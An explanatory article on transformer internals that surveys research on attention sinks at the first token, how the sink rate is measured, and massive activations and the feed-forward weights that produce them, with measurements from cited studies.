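# Position-specific computation in transformers: attention sinks, the first token and massive activations

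## Shared weights, token positions and the start of a sequence

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually a text, by applying the same learned numbers, called weights, at every position. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and large language models now build on it. Although the weights are shared, trained models use some positions, especially the first, for jobs that no other position does. The first token often becomes an attention sink, which means it draws a large share of the network's attention whatever its content. It also often carries massive activations, a handful of internal values far larger than the rest.

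*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) connects attention sinks and massive activations with engineering problems that include storing a model's numbers at lower precision and running a model on very long texts. Both phenomena also matter for working out how a trained network computes its answers, because the same weights can do different things at different token positions, which is easy to overlook.

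### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token has a position, counted from 0, so the first token is at position 0 (some papers start at 1). A lookup table, the embedding, then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, this list has 12,288 entries, or channels.

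From there on the model keeps one running vector per position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream and define it as the original embedding plus the outputs of all previous layers. A layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Neither block overwrites the vector; each one adds something to it:

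$$h \leftarrow h + F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h))$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream and $F$ is the next block. Since blocks can only add, a value that an early block writes into a channel stays there until a later block adds its negative. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into probabilities for the next token, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields 1,000 predictions.

RMSNorm rescales the vector before a block reads it. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper version of an older method, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. For a vector with $d$ channels,

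$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_c = g_c\,\frac{h_c}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{m=1}^{d} h_m^2}}$$

where $g_c$ is a learned scale for channel $c$. Multiplying the whole vector by ten leaves the result unchanged, so a block receives the direction of the residual stream but not its length. One very large entry, on the other hand, shrinks all the others. Leaving the learned scales aside, RMSNorm turns the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) into itself, but it turns (1, 1, 1, 1000) into roughly (0.002, 0.002, 0.002, 2).

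Zhang and Sennrich found that models with RMSNorm performed about as well as models with LayerNorm, with running times 7% to 64% shorter. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all use RMSNorm. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after each block, but most current language models normalise before it, which is called pre-norm.

### Attention and the causal mask

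Attention is the only operation in a transformer that moves information from one position to another. An attention block contains many heads, which run in parallel with separate weights and add their results to the residual stream independently. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers.

At every position $i$, a head multiplies the normalised residual stream by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares the arrangement to a memory addressed by content: the query is a request, the keys are addresses and the values are the contents. The head scores each key against the query, turns the scores into weights, and uses the weights to average the values:

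$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m=0}^{i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j=0}^{i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the query and key point in the same direction. Each of these vectors has $d_k$ entries, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$. Very large scores would leave almost no gradient for training. A fourth matrix maps the average $z_i$ back to the dimension of the residual stream.

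The middle formula is the softmax, and much of the later argument depends on it. It makes every score positive by exponentiation and then divides by the total, so for each query the weights sum to 1:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{i} \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

A head therefore cannot give a low weight to everything. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same weights as scores of −8, −9 and −10, even though the second set indicates a poor match at every position. A head also cannot give exactly zero weight to any single available position. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) notes that softmax never returns exactly zero. Even when no available position holds anything useful to a head, its weights still sum to one. How much the head then adds to the residual stream depends on the values it averages.

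The sums above run only from 0 to $i$ because the causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. Without the mask, a model in training could copy the next token instead of predicting it. Vaswani and colleagues implement the mask by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which the exponential turns into a weight of zero.

In a simplified example with the three-token sequence "The cat sat", every query in one head gives position 0 a score of 2, position 1 a score of 1 and position 2 a score of 0. The head's weights are then as follows.

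| Query at | Weight on 0 ("The") | Weight on 1 ("cat") | Weight on 2 ("sat") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0 ("The") | 1 | masked | masked |
| Position 1 ("cat") | 0.73 | 0.27 | masked |
| Position 2 ("sat") | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

Position 0 can attend only to itself, so it gives itself a weight of 1 whatever its score. This is known as self-only attention, and it happens in every head of every layer, so the residual stream at position 0 never contains anything about the rest of the text. The columns of the attention matrix show that all three queries can attend to position 0, two can attend to position 1, and only "sat" can attend to "sat". In a text of 1,000 tokens, 1,000 queries can attend to position 0 and only one can attend to the last position.

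The feed-forward block does no mixing at all. Vaswani and colleagues describe it as a small network applied "to each position separately and identically":

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

Two positions with identical input vectors get identical outputs from this block. Most current models use a variant that multiplies two projections of the input together, but it also processes each position separately.

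### Word order and the BOS token

The attention score depends only on a query vector and a key vector, with no separate term for token position. Designers therefore add positional encodings, two kinds of which are relevant here.

With learned encodings, the model adds a trained vector for each position to the embedding of the token there, so position 0 has its own vector before the first layer. "Attention Is All You Need" reports nearly identical results with learned encodings and with fixed sine and cosine waves.

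Rotary encodings, which the Llama models use, rotate each query and key by angles proportional to its position before the head takes their dot product. Shifting both tokens by the same number of positions rotates both vectors equally and leaves the dot product unchanged, so position affects the score only through the distance between the two tokens.

Many models also place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which represents no text, at position 0 of every input. Because position 0 can attend only to itself, at each layer the BOS token's residual stream is identical across inputs. Other models start with the first token of the text, so the contents of position 0 vary from one input to the next.

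### Circuits

In interpretability research, a "circuit" is a group of parts in a trained network that does an identifiable job. The usage comes from work on image networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a computational subgraph of a neural network, consisting of a set of features, often single neurons, and the weighted connections between them. One of its examples is a neuron that responds to curves of a certain orientation. The neuron has strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors of the same orientation in an earlier layer, positioned along the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation.

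*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit in a language model as a minimal subgraph of the model's computation graph that carries out a specific task. The nodes are typically attention heads, neurons or whole layers. For example, the task might be to complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. To find the circuit, researchers replace the value passed along one connection with the corresponding value from a different input, such as one where the war started in 1701, and measure how much the answer changes.

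The word "circuit" can mean a pattern in the weights, which exists before the model reads any input, or a record of what the model did on one particular prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) covers both. Its attribution graphs trace the steps behind a single output, and each active feature in a graph has a specific token position. Its "global weights" are connections between features that hold across prompts and aren't tied to any position.

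### One filter for a whole image

Convolutional networks, the standard architecture for images before transformers, are the most familiar example of a network repeating a single mechanism across its whole input. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of learned weights, called a filter or kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it at every location.

For example, a filter might subtract each pixel in a row from its right-hand neighbour. On the row 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 it produces 0, 5, 0, 0, where the 5 marks the edge between dark and bright. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, so that the row reads 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, the output becomes 0, 0, 5, 0, which is the same response shifted by one pixel.

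This property is translation equivariance: shifting the input shifts the output and changes nothing else. If $T_s$ stands for a shift by $s$ places, a layer $f$ is translation equivariant when

$$f(T_s x) = T_s f(x)$$

for every input $x$ and every shift $s$. It differs from translation invariance, where the output does not change at all, as when a classifier answers "cat" wherever in the picture the cat happens to be.

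Weiler, in *Convolutional networks & translation equivariance*, shows that a layer is translation equivariant if and only if it shares its weights across locations. An equivariant linear layer must be a convolution, and any constant that an equivariant layer adds to its output must be the same at every location. The result assumes that the image has no borders, which is not true of real pictures, and that the layer does not skip locations.

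Without shared weights, the first layer of a network trained on images learns the same edge detectors separately for each part of the picture. Convolution builds those translated copies into the architecture. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) points out that this made learning from data far more efficient. Convolution also made such networks easier to study, because a curve detector has the same weights in the top left corner as in the middle, so researchers need to analyse it only once.

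Transformers are similar enough to be treated the same way. Vaswani and colleagues note that the feed-forward block is equivalent to two convolutions with kernel size 1. An attention head differs from a convolution because it computes its mixing proportions from the content of each input, but it uses the same query, key and value matrices at every position. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) also applies the notion of equivariance to attention scores, which are equivariant when the score between two tokens depends only on their relative positions.

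### The replication claim

The replication claim is that a transformer runs the same circuit at every token position. The argument is that a circuit consists of weights and the parts they connect, and the weights are the same at every position, so any circuit present at one position is present at all of them. The weights are shared by construction, but the claim is also about what a trained model does with them.

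The assumption that an attention head uses the same mechanism at every token position is appealing mostly because it leaves researchers less to explain. GPT-3 has 9,216 attention heads, and each runs 1,000 times on a text of 1,000 tokens, for a total of about nine million head computations. If the assumption holds, researchers have 9,216 mechanisms to explain and can study each one at whichever position is most convenient. An explanation worked out on short prompts would also apply to long ones.

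Much of the software for finding circuits doesn't distinguish between token positions. *InversionView* (2024) notes that the circuit discovery literature defines circuits by their components and not by input positions. Haklay and colleagues point out that once an automatic method includes an attention head in a circuit, it treats the head as contributing equally at every position. Researchers who trace circuits by hand have often separated positions. For example, one well-known analysis of how GPT-2 identifies the indirect object of a sentence uses five token roles, including the first mention of the subject and the end of the prompt. Automatic methods remain common, and the one in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still keeps or drops each connection at all token positions at once.

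## What an attention sink is and how it is measured

In trained language models, many attention heads send most of their attention to position 0, almost regardless of which token is there. A head that did the same job at every position would instead attend to whichever tokens were relevant to the query.

### High attention without relevance

An attention sink is a position that receives a large share of attention from nearly every later query and keeps that share when a different token takes its place. It appears as a vertical stripe in a plot of the attention matrix. High attention from a single query isn't enough. In "Marie lost her keys because she was in a hurry", a head that links pronouns to names might give "Marie" 90% of the attention from "she", but that weight would disappear if the first word were "Yesterday", and the query at "hurry" might give "Marie" little weight. Su, Zhang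 and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, treat the mismatch between high attention and low information as the essential property.

The softmax makes such concentration easy. Suppose a query scores position 0 at 10 and 1,000 other keys at 0. The share of position 0 is then

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+1000} \approx \frac{22{,}026}{23{,}026} \approx 0.96$$

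Each of the other keys gets about 0.004% of the attention. With a score of 7, position 0 would get about half, and with a score of 0 it would get 0.1%. In a longer text, position 0 needs a larger lead over the other scores to get the same share. If there were 100,000 other keys with scores of 0, a score of 10 would give position 0 only 18% of the attention.

Deleting position 0 from the example makes each of the other 1,000 weights 23 times larger, because the weights must still sum to 1. The values at those positions, which together made up 4% of the head's average, now make up all of it. Something similar happened in the experiment that gave attention sinks their name.

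### The streaming-cache experiment

Researchers had described this pattern before the term "attention sink" existed. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) cite 2019 work that called it "null attention", and a similar "no-op" pattern that other researchers found in BERT, an early language model without a causal mask. The current term comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* by Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), who ran into the pattern while trying to save memory.

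A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The cache keeps growing in a long conversation. Window attention limits its size by keeping only the most recent tokens and dropping the oldest one whenever a new one arrives. The dropped tokens are far away and mostly irrelevant to the next word, so one would expect predictions to get only slightly worse.

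Xiao and colleagues measured the loss as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. They ran Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book with a 1,024-entry cache.

| Contents of the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 most recent tokens | 5158.07 |
| First 4 tokens and 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4 tokens, and 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

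All three caches are the same size, so the difference comes from four entries. The model failed as soon as the first tokens left the cache, and keeping them there restored its performance. In the last row, four line breaks replaced the real opening of the book and worked almost as well, so the researchers concluded that position matters more than meaning. Later measurements on random tokens are better evidence, because line breaks sometimes become sinks in the middle of a text too.

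The size of the failure varied between models. On 400,000 tokens from the same collection of books, perplexity without the first tokens was 3359.95 for Llama-2-7B and 460.29 for MPT-7B, but only 17.90 for Falcon-7B and 21.62 for Pythia-12B. Keeping only the first token lowered it to about 15 for MPT and about 12 for both Falcon and Pythia, and keeping more made almost no difference for these three models. Llama-2-7B improved from 11.88 with one token to 9.59 with four, so the common advice to keep four tokens is based mainly on the Llama models.

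Xiao and colleagues suspected that Llama-2 used several tokens as attention sinks because its training sequences had no consistent first token. Its developers had inserted a BOS token before each paragraph but cut the text into chunks afterwards, so position 0 usually held an arbitrary token. The researchers tested this idea by training small models with 160 million parameters. An ordinary model reached its best perplexity, 18.05, only when the first two tokens were kept in the cache. A model trained with the same extra learnable token at the start of every sample reached 18.01 when that was the only initial token kept, and its perplexity rose to 1,235 when that token was left out.

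StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens in the cache permanently and slides the window over the rest. It numbers positions by their place in the cache, so the distance between the sink and the current token never exceeds the cache size. Models using it processed more than 4 million tokens at stable perplexity and ran up to 22.2 times faster per token than when the window was recomputed at each step. They still couldn't use text that had left the cache, and in a question-answering test, accuracy fell to zero once the answer was no longer there. According to MIT Han Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, software from HuggingFace and NVIDIA and models from OpenAI now include the mechanism.

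### The sink rate

Xiao and colleagues showed sinks mostly through plots of attention, which is impractical for a model with thousands of heads. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced the measure that most later work uses, including *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026). Let $\alpha_{ik}^{l,h}$ be the weight that the query at position $i$ gives to position $k$ in head $h$ of layer $l$. For a text of $T$ tokens, the first step is to average this weight over all the queries that can attend to position $k$:

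$$\bar{\alpha}_k^{l,h} = \frac{1}{T-k}\sum_{i=k}^{T-1} \alpha_{ik}^{l,h}$$

The second step is to count the heads in which this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, and to divide by the number of heads. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads each,

$$\mathrm{Sink}_k^{\epsilon} = \frac{\#\{(l,h) : \bar{\alpha}_k^{l,h} > \epsilon\}}{LH}$$

where $\#$ stands for the number of pairs of layer $l$ and head $h$ that meet the condition. This is the sink rate. A rate of 90% for position 0 means that in nine heads out of ten, position 0 gets more than a share $\epsilon$ of the attention from the average query.

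Gu and colleagues chose $\epsilon = 0.3$ and acknowledge that no principle determines this value. They wanted a threshold that was strict but not too sensitive to the length of the text. Length matters because in a short text every key gets a large share of attention anyway, and position 0 gets the largest because the first queries have few or no other keys to attend to. In the three-token example "The cat sat", position 0 received weights of 1, 0.73 and 0.67, an average of 0.80, so the head would count as a sink head even though its scores barely differed.

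The table below shows how strong this effect is. The middle column gives the average share of attention that position 0 receives in a head that scores all keys equally. The right-hand column gives how much higher position 0 must score than the other keys, assuming those all score the same, for the head to pass the threshold of 0.3.

| Tokens in the text | Share of position 0 at equal scores | Lead needed to pass 0.3 |
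|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.34 | none |
| 16 | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| 64 | 0.07 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 5.0 |

In a text of eight tokens, even a head that spreads its attention evenly counts as having a sink. Gu and colleagues found that measured sink rates tend to fall as texts get longer, so they fixed the length $T$ at 64 tokens for their comparisons. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applies the threshold of 0.3 to Falcon-Mamba-7B, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention heads. The paper's samples are only 16 tokens long, so its rates aren't comparable with rates measured at 64.

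Attention sinks also appear in long texts. Xiao and colleagues fed Llama-2-7B sequences of 4,096 tokens and measured how much attention the last token gave to the first. In most layers above the bottom two, the first token often received more than half of the attention, compared with the 0.02% it would have received if attention were spread equally.

Counting heads also discards information. A head that gives position 0 an average attention of 0.31 counts as much as one that gives it 0.99, while a head at 0.29 isn't counted. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, object to averaging over layers because a change confined to the first few layers barely affects the total, so they compute the rate from a chosen layer upwards.

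Su and colleagues describe an alternative that compares positions with each other. A token is a sink if the total attention it receives is more than $\tau$ times the average total, with $\tau$ as high as 1,000. Each query's attention weights sum to 1, so the average total is also 1, and a token's total can exceed 1,000 only in a text with more than 1,000 tokens. This criterion therefore has the opposite bias, because no token in a short text can qualify as a sink.

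### How common sinks are

Sinks at position 0 are nearly universal in large language models by the standard measure. Gu and colleagues found rates of 99% for Llama-3-8B, 97% for Mistral-7B, 92% for Llama-2-7B and 77% for GPT2-XL. Even Pythia-14M, with 14 million parameters, had sinks. Training a base model further to make it a chat model usually changed the rate only slightly.

They also replaced the text with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The rate stayed at 91% for Llama-3-8B and 90% for Llama-2-7B, and fell to 75% for Mistral-7B. Relevance can't explain these rates, because the tokens in a random sequence aren't relevant to one another. When they repeated a single token throughout, the rate in the Llama and Mistral models dropped to zero. All positions then have the same residual stream, so attention spreads evenly and no position passes the threshold.

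Peng and colleagues measured more recent models on texts of at most 64 tokens, with the BOS token included. Each column shows the average over all layers from the given one to the last, with layers numbered from 0.

| Model | From layer 0 | From layer 1 | From layer 2 | From layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 93.69% | 95.52% | 95.39% | 95.23% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 90.32% | 92.07% | 91.53% | 90.89% |
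| Llama 3.2-3B | 96.14% | 96.83% | 96.71% | 96.58% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.45% | 88.27% | 87.91% | 87.50% |

Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers, and its average rate rises from 93.69% in the first column to 95.52% in the second, which excludes layer 0. The rate in layer 0 must therefore be only about 37%. The same calculation gives about 99% for layer 1, so the sink is weak in the first layer and almost complete in the second.

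Barbero and colleagues used a much stricter threshold, 0.8, on 170 prompts. The share of heads above it was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model, which has 16,128 heads. The gap between 46% and 94% for the 8B model comes largely from the threshold, so a sink rate is hard to interpret without its $\epsilon$. Comparing the three models at the same threshold is more informative, and it shows a higher share of strong sinks in the larger models. Barbero and colleagues also measured the share of all attention that goes to the BOS token, which is almost 80% in the 405B model for a typical prompt.

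The type of text seems to matter less, though the findings differ. Gu and colleagues saw negligible differences between the 17 domains of the Pile, a large training dataset. Khalil's *The Singular Anchor* compared five categories of text in GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models and found the strongest attention to the first token in short texts and the weakest in code. The result for short texts may partly reflect the arithmetic above. The result for code doesn't necessarily contradict Gu and colleagues, since attention can weaken considerably before a head falls below 0.3. Khalil also found that the first token attracts far more attention than the next few. This fits the models that recovered with one cached token better than it fits Llama-2-7B.

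### Other tokens that become sinks

Position 0 is the most common sink but not the only one. Sun and colleagues also name delimiters such as periods and newlines, and Su and colleagues add words with little meaning of their own. Which tokens act as sinks depends on the model. For one example sentence in LLaMA2-70B, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports sinks at the starting token and the token "2". In Mistral-7B without a BOS token, *House of Cards* (2024) locates the sink-like token at the first period instead of the first position. Xiao and colleagues found that most layers in BERT concentrate attention on the separator token, which marks the end of a text segment. BERT's tokens can all attend to each other, so a sink doesn't require a causal mask.

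These extra sinks usually appear in the same early layers as the one at position 0 and last as long. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe another kind in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*. These secondary sinks form in the middle layers, attract less attention and last for 2 to 22 layers. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, for example, the tokens at positions 1120 and 2768 were not sinks up to layer 22, but then became sinks. They tested 11 model families and found secondary sinks mainly in Qwen models and their derivatives, but not in Llama 3.1 or CodeLlama.

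In Qwen3-14B, newlines and spaces each made up 20% of the secondary sinks, the digit 1 made up 14%, and the digit 0 made up 10%. Wong and colleagues call such tokens semantically uninformative, but this is doubtful for the digits, because the texts were solutions to mathematics problems, where a digit can determine the answer. They identified sinks by how closely a token's residual stream aligned with that of the BOS token, not by a sink rate, so their counts can't be compared with the percentages above.

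### Designs with few sinks or none

Sinks develop during training. In a 60-million-parameter model, Gu and colleagues saw them emerge between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the sinks disappeared when the researchers cut the training data far enough. In the 7-billion-parameter models that Sun and colleagues trained from scratch, the sink rate was 46.0% after 100 billion tokens and 63.3% after 200 billion.

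Whether sinks form also depends on the context length used in training. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on different context lengths, with the same total number of tokens. They found essentially no sinks at 128 tokens and many more at longer contexts. Restricting attention to a small window has an effect similar to training on short contexts. In the window models of Gu and colleagues, queries whose window included position 0 attended heavily to it, but later queries did not attend heavily to the oldest token in their window instead. Peng and colleagues note that in models that mix windowed and full attention, only the full-attention layers have a sink at position 0.

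Narrow heads have few sinks as well. When Sun and colleagues reduced the number of entries in each query and key from 128 to 8, the sink rate fell from 46.0% to 4.1%. But perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.3, so this is not a practical way to remove sinks.

Changing the softmax harms the model less. Gu and colleagues replaced it with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so the weights no longer have to sum to 1. In models with 1 billion parameters, the sink rate dropped from 45.11% to 2.46%, while the loss on unseen text rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. To compare the rates, they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to 1 when measuring sinks. In their smaller models, the sink rate was 0.44% with the unconstrained sigmoid and 30.24% when the sigmoid weights had to sum to 1 during training.

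Another option is to keep the softmax and multiply a head's output by a gate, whose values are computed from the residual stream at the query's position. A gate near zero suppresses the head's output without a sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports no attention sink in gated models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Sun and colleagues tested several kinds of gate and found that separate gates for each head removed the sinks, with minimal effect on perplexity. A single gate shared by all heads at a token left more of the sinks in place, and gates that depended only on the position or on the token's embedding left strong sinks.

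## What massive activations are and how they relate to sinks

Tokens that act as attention sinks usually also carry massive activations, which are entries in the residual stream hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Early work concluded from this overlap that massive activations cause sinks. Later experiments have produced sinks without activations of the usual size, and massive activations with few sinks.

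### Size and location

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* loosely defines an entry in the residual stream as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer. The table below shows the largest magnitudes in one middle layer of three models.

| Model | Four largest magnitudes | Median |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2622, 1547, 802, 477 | 0.2 |
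| LLaMA2-13B | 1264, 781, 51, 51 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7100, 5296, 1015, 468 | 0.3 |

For a short sentence, the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B has about 40,000 entries in each layer, and at most four of them are massive activations. Massive activations differ from outlier features, which were discovered earlier and are channels with moderately large values at many tokens. LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier features and LLaMA2-13B has 25, and none of these channels has massive activations.

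Sun and colleagues list five regularities that hold across models and prompts:

1. Massive activations appear only in the middle layers.
2. They occupy a small number of channels. In LLaMA2-7B these are always channels 1415 and 2533, and in Llama 3 8B they are channels 788, 1384 and 4062.
3. The affected channels become large together.
4. The ratios between these channels stay almost fixed. In LLaMA2-7B the two largest magnitudes in the table have a ratio of 1.69 and the next two a ratio of 1.68, as one would expect if each pair belongs to one token.
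5. Only a few tokens have them. In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2 it is only the first token. LLaMA2-7B adds the first period or line break, and Mixtral adds other delimiters and words such as "and" and "of".

### Replacing the values with zero or with their mean

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* tests whether the large values are a harmless by-product of training. The experiment runs two models normally up to the layer where the massive activations first appear, overwrites those few entries once, and lets the computation continue. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering tasks.

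| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of ordinary entries had no effect. The models therefore depend on the large values, but those values don't have to vary with the text. Across 100 texts, the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2556.8, with a standard deviation of only 141.0. The large values act like a bias, a constant that a network adds regardless of its input.

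Not every model depends on massive activations to this extent. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of architectures in which suppressing them was not always harmful.

### Injection, plateau and cancellation

Sun and colleagues followed the large values through the whole network and found that one or two early blocks inject them and one or a few late blocks remove them. They count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so a 32-layer model has 64 blocks, and the even-numbered ones are feed-forward.

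| Model | Number of blocks | Injecting blocks | Cancelling blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Massive activations persist through the middle blocks without needing to be maintained, because the values those blocks add to the same channels are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. A channel that holds 2,000 after block 4 might change by 2 to 20 at each later block, until a late block adds about −2,000.

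The cancellation probably matters for prediction, because the model normalises the residual stream once more before it computes probabilities for the next token. Without the cancelling blocks, a value of 2,000 would remain in the first token's vector, and the normalisation would shrink all the other values. The model would then have little information for predicting the second token.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sudden onset in ten models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and DeepSeek families. In Qwen3-4B it comes at layer 7, whether the prompt has 10 tokens or more than 1,000. But papers don't always agree on the layer. Shi and colleagues place the onset at layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B, while *House of Cards* places it at layer 2 in the closely related Llama-3-8B.

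### How a feed-forward block amplifies one direction

Every injecting block in the table is a feed-forward block. In these models it uses a variant called SwiGLU, which multiplies two projections of its input:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(a) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-a}}$$

Here $x$ is the normalised residual stream at one position, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. For example, it maps 5 to 4.97 and −5 to −0.03. Sun and colleagues found that for tokens about to receive massive activations, SiLU changes its inputs very little, so the derivation can leave it out.

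Each hidden unit $i$ then multiplies two dot products with the same vector. If $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the unit's rows in $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, and $D_{ki}$ is the weight from the unit to output channel $k$, the output in that channel is

$$y_k \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x) = x^\top S_k\, x$$

The symmetric matrix $S_k$ collects all the weights that affect channel $k$. Any symmetric matrix amounts to a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with its own gain, its eigenvalue. For most channels of Llama 2 7B no gain stands out. For the massive channels a single gain $\lambda$ is far larger than the others, which leaves

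$$y_k \approx \lambda\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

where $s$ is the direction with that gain, scaled to length 1. The individual weights show the same structure: a few hidden units have abnormally large output weights, and their rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ are almost parallel, so the two dot products come close to being a square.

RMSNorm gives $x$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, if its learned scales are treated as part of the weight matrices that follow. With $\theta$ as the angle between $x$ and $s$, the dot product is $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, and therefore

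$$y_k \approx \lambda\, d \cos^2\theta$$

The last line of the derivation in Sun and colleagues is $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, which leaves out the square. The difference is large when, for example, $d = 4096$ and $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Input vector | $\cos\theta$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Points along $s$ | 1 | 2048 |
| 60° away from $s$ | 0.5 | 512 |
| About 84° away from $s$ | 0.1 | 20 |
| Random direction (average) | about 0.016 | 0.5 |

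The approximation fails for a vector pointing opposite to $s$. Such a vector would have the same square, but SiLU turns the large negative input into almost zero.

The formula explains most of the regularities. Few channels become massive because few have a large gain. The massive channels share nearly the same direction $s$, so an input that triggers one triggers all of them. Their ratios stay fixed because $d\cos^2\theta$ is the same for every channel and only $\lambda$ differs. Few tokens are affected because a typical vector in 4,096 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction. The first token is an exception because it can attend only to itself. This makes each early attention block a fixed linear map, which moves almost any token in that position towards $s$.

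The feed-forward block applies the same weights at every position, but it produces a value in the thousands at position 0 and values near zero at most other positions.

SwiGLU makes the amplification efficient, but the amplification doesn't require it. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different feed-forward blocks and recorded the sink rate and the largest value in the residual stream.

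| Feed-forward block | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3818 |
| Older design with GeLU | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3369 |
| A single linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Replaced by more attention | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

The last two designs cannot square their input in one step. They build large values gradually over several layers and reach less than a fifth of the size. Removing parts of a trained model supports the same conclusion. When Shi and colleagues removed the feed-forward block at the onset layer of Qwen3-4B, the first token still developed raised values in the middle layers, but these faded in deeper layers. When they removed only the normalisation before that block, the massive activations remained but were much smaller.

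### Massive weights

A few hidden units do the amplifying, so a few weights matter disproportionately. *House of Cards* defines massive weights as the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ that feed the most active hidden units of the injecting block when the BOS token is at position 0. For the top five units in Llama-3-8B, these are 2 × 5 × 4,096 = 40,960 weights, or 0.0005% of the model.

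The researchers first set these five pairs of rows to zero. In a second test, they kept these rows and set all the other rows in the same two matrices to zero. Each cell below gives average perplexity on three text collections and average accuracy on five tasks.

| Model | Original | Massive weights zeroed | All other rows zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.2 / 73.0% | 122.7 / 39.4% | 21.0 / 71.0% |
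| Llama-3-70B | 5.4 / 80.1% | 7707 / 38.9% | 6.9 / 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.6 / 81.3% | 1135 / 38.1% | 5.8 / 76.4% |

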